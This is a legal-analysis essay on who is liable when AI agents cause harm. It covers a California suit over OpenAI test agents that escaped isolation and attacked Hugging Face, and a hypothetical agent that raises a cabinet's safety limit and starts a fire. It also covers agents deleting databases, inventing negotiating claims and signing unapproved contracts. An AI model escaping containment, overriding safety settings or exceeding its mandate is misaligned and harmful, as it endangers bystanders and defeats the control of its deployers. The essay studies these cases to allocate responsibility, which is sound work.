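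The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's August timeline, an internal alert started its investigation on July 19, and staff made the connection the next day and then notified Hugging Face. By the company's own account, the alert came nine days after an agent first obtained working Hugging Face credentials. No court has yet made findings in any of these cases.

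### The defence that AB 316 removes

LASST's complaint also cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026 that added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section does not create a new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and can show that somebody else was partly at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

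A defendant cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do it. A judge may find this rule difficult to apply, because the same engineer could testify in support of both arguments. The most sensible reading is that the company can use the testimony to show that it was not careless, but not to show that the agent's independent choice broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. If OpenAI's tests were careless, for example, it could not escape liability by saying that the agents chose Hugging Face.

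The word "used" also means that PocketOS, like Anthropic, could not blame the agent's autonomy if one of PocketOS's customers sued it in California. It could still point to Railway's handling of the backups.

### One fire, three kinds of liability

Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to have every laptop charged by 8 a.m. The laptops are in a cabinet that cuts the power when it overheats, and the agent has access to the building's control software. The cabinet overheats during the night and cuts the power, so the agent raises the temperature limit. The cabinet catches fire and burns a cleaner who works for another firm. The fire also destroys her own laptop, which she had left in the cabinet, and the family photos on it. The manager never asked for the limit to change, and nobody at the agent's developer had thought about charging cabinets.

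In a negligence claim, the cleaner could argue that the office should not have given the agent access to safety settings, or that the developer should have made the agent ask before changing them. The office and the developer can each answer that they took reasonable precautions, and if the court agrees with both, the claim fails.

English courts would probably scrutinize the developer most closely. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. English law does not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers they did not create, but A&O Shearman adds that a developer could be liable for having created a "source of danger".

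The company that made the underlying model may be less likely to be held liable than the company that built the agent. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. The agent's builder knew its product would change settings in buildings, but the model's developer may not have.

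Vicarious liability helps the cleaner only if a person was careless. If the manager ignored a warning about the agent's access, the manager's employer has to pay for her mistake, because she made it while doing her job. But the employer isn't vicariously liable for the agent, because that requires a wrong by somebody else, and software that isn't a legal person cannot commit one. If a human caretaker had raised the limit to get the laptops charged, he would have been doing his job badly, and his employer would normally have to pay. Replacing him with an agent could therefore leave the cleaner worse off.

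Some duties close part of this gap because whoever owes them cannot pass the responsibility to someone else. For example, an employer must provide its staff with a safe system of work, even if it relies on others to do so. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) lists these non-delegable duties among the subjects that the Taskforce's final statement expanded on. If the fire had burned the office's own receptionist, she would have a better claim against the office than the cleaner has.

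Under strict product liability, the cleaner would only have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes closer to a direct answer for agents than AB 316 or the Taskforce's statement does.

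The cleaner could claim for both her burns and her photos under the directive, which covers the loss of data that people do not use professionally. If the technology made the defect too hard to prove, the court could presume the defect once she had shown that it was likely. The developer could still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. This is harder than proving reasonable care, because showing that a careful company would have missed the defect isn't enough.

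The cleaner's position in the United States depends on the state. Courts disagree about whether software by itself is a product, though Judge Conway let product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app continue. Courts in many states also ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design, which brings the test close to negligence.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS or Hugging Face, because it compensates people, not companies. PocketOS's claim would also have failed because the data it lost was professional, and Hugging Face's because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. The EU has scrapped a separate proposal for an AI liability directive, as Ashurst's *AI* notes, so companies harmed by an agent must rely mainly on contract and on each country's own law of fault. Britain has chosen much the same approach, and Clyde & Co's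 *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that English law needs no special regime for AI.

### The act or the kind of act

Under most of these rules, a defendant can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the defendant had to be able to foresee the particular act, developers of AI agents would almost always win, because agents are designed to act without anyone planning their steps in advance.

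Courts have generally not required that the exact accident be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and exploded, badly burning an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. The eruption came from a chemical change in the cover that nobody then knew about, and the judges treated it as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable.

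So the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a lot depends on how broadly a judge describes it. The charging fire can be described in at least three ways:

- An agent raises the temperature limit on a charging cabinet. Nobody foresaw this.
- An agent changes a safety setting that prevents it from finishing its task. A developer in 2026 should expect this.
- An AI system does something harmful. This is always foreseeable, so it would make developers pay for everything.

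The middle description is the right one because the developer can act on it, by making the agent ask before it changes safety settings. A description too broad to suggest a precaution can't show that anyone was careless. American courts get a similar result by considering whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

On this approach, the Hugging Face attack looks foreseeable. OpenAI could not have predicted which company its agents would attack, and it called the incident "unprecedented". But models told to hack might hack something outside the test, and that risk is one obvious reason to run such a test in isolation, so OpenAI cannot easily say that it never considered it. This argument supports the claim in the state's complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", without relying on later events. OpenAI has a stronger argument that it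 took care, because it had tested the isolated environment and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But it was not running the monitoring that it already used on much of its other work.

Later incidents matter more for the next defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. Four non-profits that sued five AI developers on November 12 list other incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote counts in Georgia.

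The common law on animals is a useful comparison. A dog's owner was traditionally liable without fault only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous, whereas a tiger's keeper was liable because tigers are known to be dangerous. Before July 2026, a developer could argue that its agents were like dogs that had never bitten anyone. As more incidents become public, claimants can more easily argue that agents are like tigers, and that a developer should be liable even if its own agents had never caused harm before.

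That argument can go too far. The incidents on the non-profits' list vary in kind, and bypassing a paywall is not much like taking over a server. The behavior of a research model with reduced safeguards on a hacking test is also weak evidence of how a shopping agent will behave with its normal safeguards on, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference supports that distinction. The cleaner would do better to find cases in which an ordinary commercial agent removed an obstacle to its task.

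Coding agents have a clearer record. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, and the story spread widely. After that and the PocketOS incident, a company that gives a coding agent the power to delete its only backups will struggle to argue that it could not have expected a deletion.

A developer has to follow research that an office manager has never heard of. The manager is entitled to rely on what the developer tells her until such incidents are common knowledge. After that, a court might reduce the compensation for her own losses if she left the agent unattended.

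One drawback is that companies may disclose less if each disclosure makes it easier to blame them for the next accident. OpenAI published a great deal about its failures, including figures that will help the people suing it. A legal duty to report incidents would be the obvious remedy, because careful companies would no longer be the only ones supplying evidence against themselves.

### When care is not enough

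Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution. It tested the agent around safety equipment, made it ask before changing settings and monitored its work, but the agent still found a way to raise the limit. The argument against making the developer pay is that doing so would not have prevented the fire, because there was nothing more the developer should have done. It would only raise the price of a useful product and perhaps discourage tests like OpenAI's that show what a model can do before anyone releases it. The Hangzhou court gave a similar reason for refusing to apply strict liability to a chatbot's false information.

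The best-known reply comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who pointed out in 1980 that fault-based liability makes companies careful but does not make them account for the harm that remains. Suppose that, even with all reasonable care, the agent causes one such fire for every 10 million nights of use, and each fire costs $500,000, which averages five cents a night. If the developer pays only when it is careless, the cleaner bears the whole loss, and the developer leaves the five cents out of its price. If the developer always pays, it can add the five cents to its price, and the offices that benefit from overnight charging share the cost.

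A rule that excuses careful companies also has a practical problem. It leaves the injured person to find out whether care would have prevented the harm, which outsiders can rarely tell. Someone who read only that OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws might have concluded that nothing could have stopped them. OpenAI found out how early its monitoring would have raised the alarm by doing its own review, with access to its own logs.

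Both replies are strongest for someone like the cleaner, who did not choose the agent and gained nothing from it. They are weaker for PocketOS, which could have kept a separate backup or negotiated better terms with its suppliers. If the developer always paid in full, its business customers would have less reason to take those precautions.

Hugging Face falls somewhere in between. It had no say in OpenAI's test, but it has to defend itself against human hackers anyway. California says in its complaint that the public "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of protection from unsafe experiments. That is right about the extra cost the experiments impose, but it cannot mean that a company with valuable data may skip ordinary security and make OpenAI pay.

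Where the fire happened could decide whether the cleaner recovers anything from a careful developer. In Lyon she could rely on strict liability under the new directive if the agent came onto the market after December 9, 2026. In Sacramento, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but she would still have to persuade a court that the agent is a product or prove that somebody was careless.

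## One agent put to every test of control

Suppose a ten-person firm that rents out laptops for conferences buys a purchasing agent from a software developer. The agent runs in a browser on the developer's server and logs in to shops with the firm's accounts. It also hands work to two other agents. The developer's search agent looks for offers, and a negotiating agent run by a second software company emails suppliers. The firm is the deployer, and its office manager, who gives the agent its tasks, is the user.

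Over a few months, the agent does something that falls under each test of control. It buys chargers for 30 cents each after a shop's pricing program fails. It opens the website of a shop that bans AI agents, and it falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. It generates a picture for the chargers' pouches. It drops a self-employed courier from the firm's delivery list. It orders a charger that burns a customer, and it mistakenly places the same order over and over.

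The table shows who would probably count as in control under each test at each of the four levels of steering. (R) marks an answer a court has given on similar facts, and (I) marks an inference from the nearest ruling.

| Test and question | Step approval | Plan approval | Goal only | Standing instruction | Nearest ruling and its deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status: could the agent itself be the actor? | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | *Amazon v. Perplexity*: the act covers only persons |
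| Predictability: who knew the 30-cent price was a mistake? | Manager (I) | Manager (I) | Nobody (I) | Nobody (I) | *Quoine*: a programmer had fixed the rules in advance |
| Direction by a user: who visited the shop that bans agents? | Manager or developer (I) | Developer (I) | Developer (I) | Developer (I) | *Power Ventures*: the company's own systems contacted Facebook |
| Control of the design: whose claim was the rival offer? | Firm (I) | Firm (I) | Firm (R) | Firm (R) | Hamm: the clinic could correct its chatbot |
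| Creative contribution: who is the picture's author? | Nobody, unless she edits it (I) | Nobody, unless she edits it (I) | Nobody (I) | Nobody (R) | *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: the applicant named only a machine |
| Human review: who decided to drop the courier? | Manager, if she really checked (R) | Manager, if the plan named him (I) | Nobody (R) | Nobody (R) | Amsterdam: Uber could not show what its reviewers added |
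| Duties of a driver: who had to catch the unsafe charger? | Manager (I) | Manager (I) | Manager and developer (I) | Developer, if it sold the agent for unattended use (I) | *Benavides*: the driver looked away, and Tesla allowed Autopilot on unsuitable roads |
| Power to stop: who could have halted the repeated order? | Manager and developer (I) | Firm and developer (I) | Firm and developer (I) | Firm and developer (I) | Ooki DAO: token holders could pause trading |

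Only 10 of the 32 answers rest on a ruling, and those rulings come from three countries, so no single court would give all ten. The manager appears in most rows under step approval but in none once she gives only a standing instruction.

### User against developer

The visit to the shop that bans agents most directly raises the question of whether the user or the developer acted. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity, the developer is the likelier visitor because its server opened the page. But *Cablevision* points to the user, the manager who asked for the shopping.

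The order still binds the firm, because electronic transactions law attributes an agent's actions to whoever put it to use. The same click can therefore make the firm the buyer and the developer the visitor to the shop's site. These results are consistent, but the developer could quickly move the browser to the manager's laptop, which would make her the visitor even though she would be choosing no more than before. Shops would then have to enforce their bans against their own customers. The technology writer Mike Masnick compares this to the recording industry's lawsuits against music fans, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for litigation.

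### Deployer against developer

The deployer and the developer could dispute which of them is responsible for the false claim about a rival's offer. Under the Hamm court's reasoning, the deployer is responsible because it chose to let software write to suppliers and can tell the software not to mention rival offers.

But the firm may have had no reason to expect the problem. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, with goals but no contract templates or suggested tactics. The agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. If models often negotiate like this, the developer is better placed than a ten-person firm to discover it and train models not to do it. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could change how its system wrote, and that reason would then apply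 to the developer.

The supplier would most naturally sue the firm, whose name is on the email. The firm would then have to recover its loss from the developer, under a contract the developer wrote.

This is harder to decide for the negotiating agent, because the firm may not know that a second software company is involved, whereas the clinic in Hamm chose its chatbot. Of the two software companies, the developer looks like the deployer, because it used the other company's agent in its own product.

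### Nobody

Under three of the tests, the answer can be "nobody", with very different consequences for the firm. If nobody knew that the 30-cent price was a mistake, the majority's approach in *Quoine* probably lets the firm keep the benefit of the deal. If nobody is the author of the picture, competitors can copy the pouches. If nobody decided to drop the courier, he may be able to demand an explanation and have a person review his case, provided he works in the European Union and the decision affects him seriously enough.

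The firm therefore does better in one dispute if the manager was inattentive, and in the other two if the manager was closely involved, and the same logs may be evidence in all three. Even if the answer is "nobody", the courier can still complain about the firm, because it is responsible for how it uses his data.

### How much people steer

AI agents can now work for much longer without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and it was doubling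 about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

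METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A purchasing agent does some work that is easy to check, such as finding a charger's price, and some that is hard to check, such as judging whether a supplier will be reliable.

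How long a model can work also does not determine how closely people supervise it, so usage data are better evidence of steering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without a stop (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

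Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, though 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who watches and steps in is rather like the supervising driver of a partly automated car, and a log of approvals alone would not show that supervision.

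Agents had the least human supervision on complex tasks. When customers' own agents acted through Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% on the most complex. The data cover only one company's customers, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures may differ for purchasing agents.

More recent figures suggest that the type of approval matters as much as the number of approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. Approving one plan may therefore be better evidence of a human choice than approving every step. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

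In a controlled experiment, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after seeing 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is large.

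If the rental firm's developer replaced the manager's approvals with such a check, the firm would probably be safer. The developer would also find it harder to argue that catching the unsafe charger was the manager's job, because the developer would have designed the check and could measure what it missed.

### Who holds the logs

Suppose the manager tells the agent to get 40 chargers by Friday at the best price it can find. By the next morning it has agreed a price of $24 each, and has committed the firm to buying 40 a month for two years, at a total cost of $23,040. Several records could help to show who chose the two-year term:

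- The firm's account with the developer holds the manager's request and any approvals she gave.
- The developer's server may hold the purchasing agent's plan, the steps it took and the instructions it passed to the negotiating agent.
- The second software company may hold the negotiating agent's drafts.
- The supplier has the emails.

The emails prove what the negotiating agent offered but not where the idea came from. The most useful record is the instruction it received from the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent asked for a single order of 40, the negotiating agent went beyond its instruction. If the purchasing agent asked only for the "best price", it failed to pass on the limit.

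In a US lawsuit, a party must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control". According to HaystackID, courts disagree about what counts as control. Some ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the document, and others whether it could get it in practice. The manager can probably export her chat history, so the firm would have to produce it. The developer's internal records are harder to get. If the supplier sues only the firm, either side may need to subpoena the developer. Even then, a federal privacy law may bar the developer from disclosing the content of messages without the account holder's consent.

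The records may also be deleted before a claimant can get them. A firm that expects a lawsuit must keep its own documents, but that duty does not stop the developer from deleting logs on its usual schedule, and a letter asking the developer to keep them isn't binding. Courts can order a provider to preserve logs, as one ordered OpenAI to do in May 2025, but OpenAI was a defendant in that case, a copyright suit by the *New York Times*. This gives claimants a reason to sue the developer as well as the firm.

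Even the company that supplies the model may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. If the negotiating agent reached its model through such requests, the supplier might see a request to draft an email but not the task behind it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical standards for communication between agents can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The register would help a supplier who does not know whom to sue, but it would not show which agent came up with the two-year term.

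### Five factors

Some scholars would treat human control as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The two-year contract is a good test of their proposals because the manager chose to buy chargers but did not choose the contract.

Gervais and Nay ask when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule, which they keep separate from whether the system is a legal person. They propose five factors:

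- Autonomy and initiative measure how far the conduct went beyond what a person directed. Here it went a long way, since nobody had mentioned a second order.
- Goal persistence means adapting to obstacles while pursuing the same aim. The emails would show it if the agent offered a longer contract after the supplier refused a discount.
- Inducement of reliance asks whether the system's design invites trust. An agent that writes fluent emails in a firm's name does.
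- Opacity asks whether anyone can reconstruct why the system acted as it did, which depends on the logs.
- Deployment context covers high-risk settings and vulnerable people, and buying chargers involves neither.

A court would probably find at least three of these factors and treat the offer as deliberate, so the firm could not dismiss it as a glitch. Gervais and Nay think that greater autonomy usually shifts risk to whoever delegated the task, so the firm would probably be bound if it had authorised this type of transaction. Much would depend on whether a judge described the type as "buying chargers" or "signing two-year contracts".

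The main weakness is that the factors describe the agent rather than the people in dispute. A high degree of autonomy counts equally against the firm that gave a vague task and the developer that built an agent able to act on it. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what developers, deployers, integrators and users each decided, but they don't say how to weigh those decisions.

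The factors are also hard to measure. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent had to set up a server while they introduced faults such as missing files. The agent never switched to a different goal. This is good evidence of persistence, but on only one kind of task. Chiappetta and Mahari stress in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) that such behaviour depends on design choices and that users have no standard way to measure it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues find in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that the factors are useful for organising evidence, but note that they are not yet part of a recognised legal test.

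### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also study the agent's behaviour, but as evidence about the people behind it. A court would first examine the system's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its processing of likely consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and trace the harm back through it. In their example, an agent receives a lawful request for a market report and sends out other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale.

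For the two-year contract, the graph would run from the manager to the purchasing agent, the negotiating agent and the supplier. The manager set the goal of a low price. The logs might show that the negotiating agent calculated the total of $23,040 before making the offer. The missing safeguard is a rule requiring the agent to ask before committing the firm to more than one order. Either the developer or the second software company could have added it, so most of the blame would fall on them.

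This is the best of the proposals for an agent that hands work to others, because it makes the court look at each handover. Its weak point is its substitute for foresight. If the agent calculated the total, the information was available to a program, but that doesn't show that anyone at the developer foresaw such a contract or should have. The court still has to decide that in the ordinary way. The graph will also have gaps wherever one of the companies kept no logs.

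### Functional equivalence

In their earlier article on "fluid agency", Mukherjee and Chang also apply their rule for inventions to copyright and harm. If reasonable record-keeping cannot separate the human's contribution from the machine's, courts would treat the two contributions as equivalent. Copyright in the pouch picture would go to the person who directed the work. For harm, strict liability or no-fault schemes covering whole enterprises or sectors would replace the search for a cause.

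This would work well for the customer burned by the unsafe charger, who could claim without finding out which agent picked it. It is less useful for the two-year contract. If the instruction between the two agents survives, the court can trace the term without the principle. If it does not, the court still has to decide which enterprise pays, and the rental firm, the developer and the second software company are all candidates.

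The rule could also give companies a reason to keep poor records. A firm that wants copyright in a picture is better off if nobody can tell how little its employee did. The requirement to keep reasonable records is meant to prevent this, so a court would have to enforce it strictly.

### Where the agent left its task

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, borrows from the law on employers. An employer is usually liable for a driver who makes a short detour to buy lunch, but not for one who takes the van on holiday, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao proposes that the court read the interaction log and classify each stage. When a person uses the system as a simple tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply. When person and agent plan together, the court would apply the rules for contractors and professional advisers. When the agent changes its own aims or takes a new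 step without checking with the user, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", responsibility would move towards the developer.

One of Yao's examples closely resembles the rental firm's problem. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or the agent chose it without consulting him.

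On this approach, the purchasing agent stayed within its task while it searched for chargers and bargained over the price, but left it when it offered a recurring order without asking. The developer would then have to explain why the agent did not stop there, because Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard includes checking the user's limits, confirming important steps and keeping logs. The logs would also ease the evidence problem.

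The comparison with a frolic is the argument's weak point, because an employee on a frolic pursues their own purposes and the agent had none. It offered the two-year contract to get the best price, which the manager had asked for. That looks more like a detour than a frolic, so by Yao's own comparison the firm would normally be liable.

Moving the loss to the developer is difficult too. Yao relies partly on strict product liability, which would rarely cover such a loss in the United States. The supplier saw only a plausible offer from the firm's own address and has no reason to care at which email the agent strayed from its task. The firm may have to honour the contract, or pay to get out of it, before it can argue with the developer about the log.
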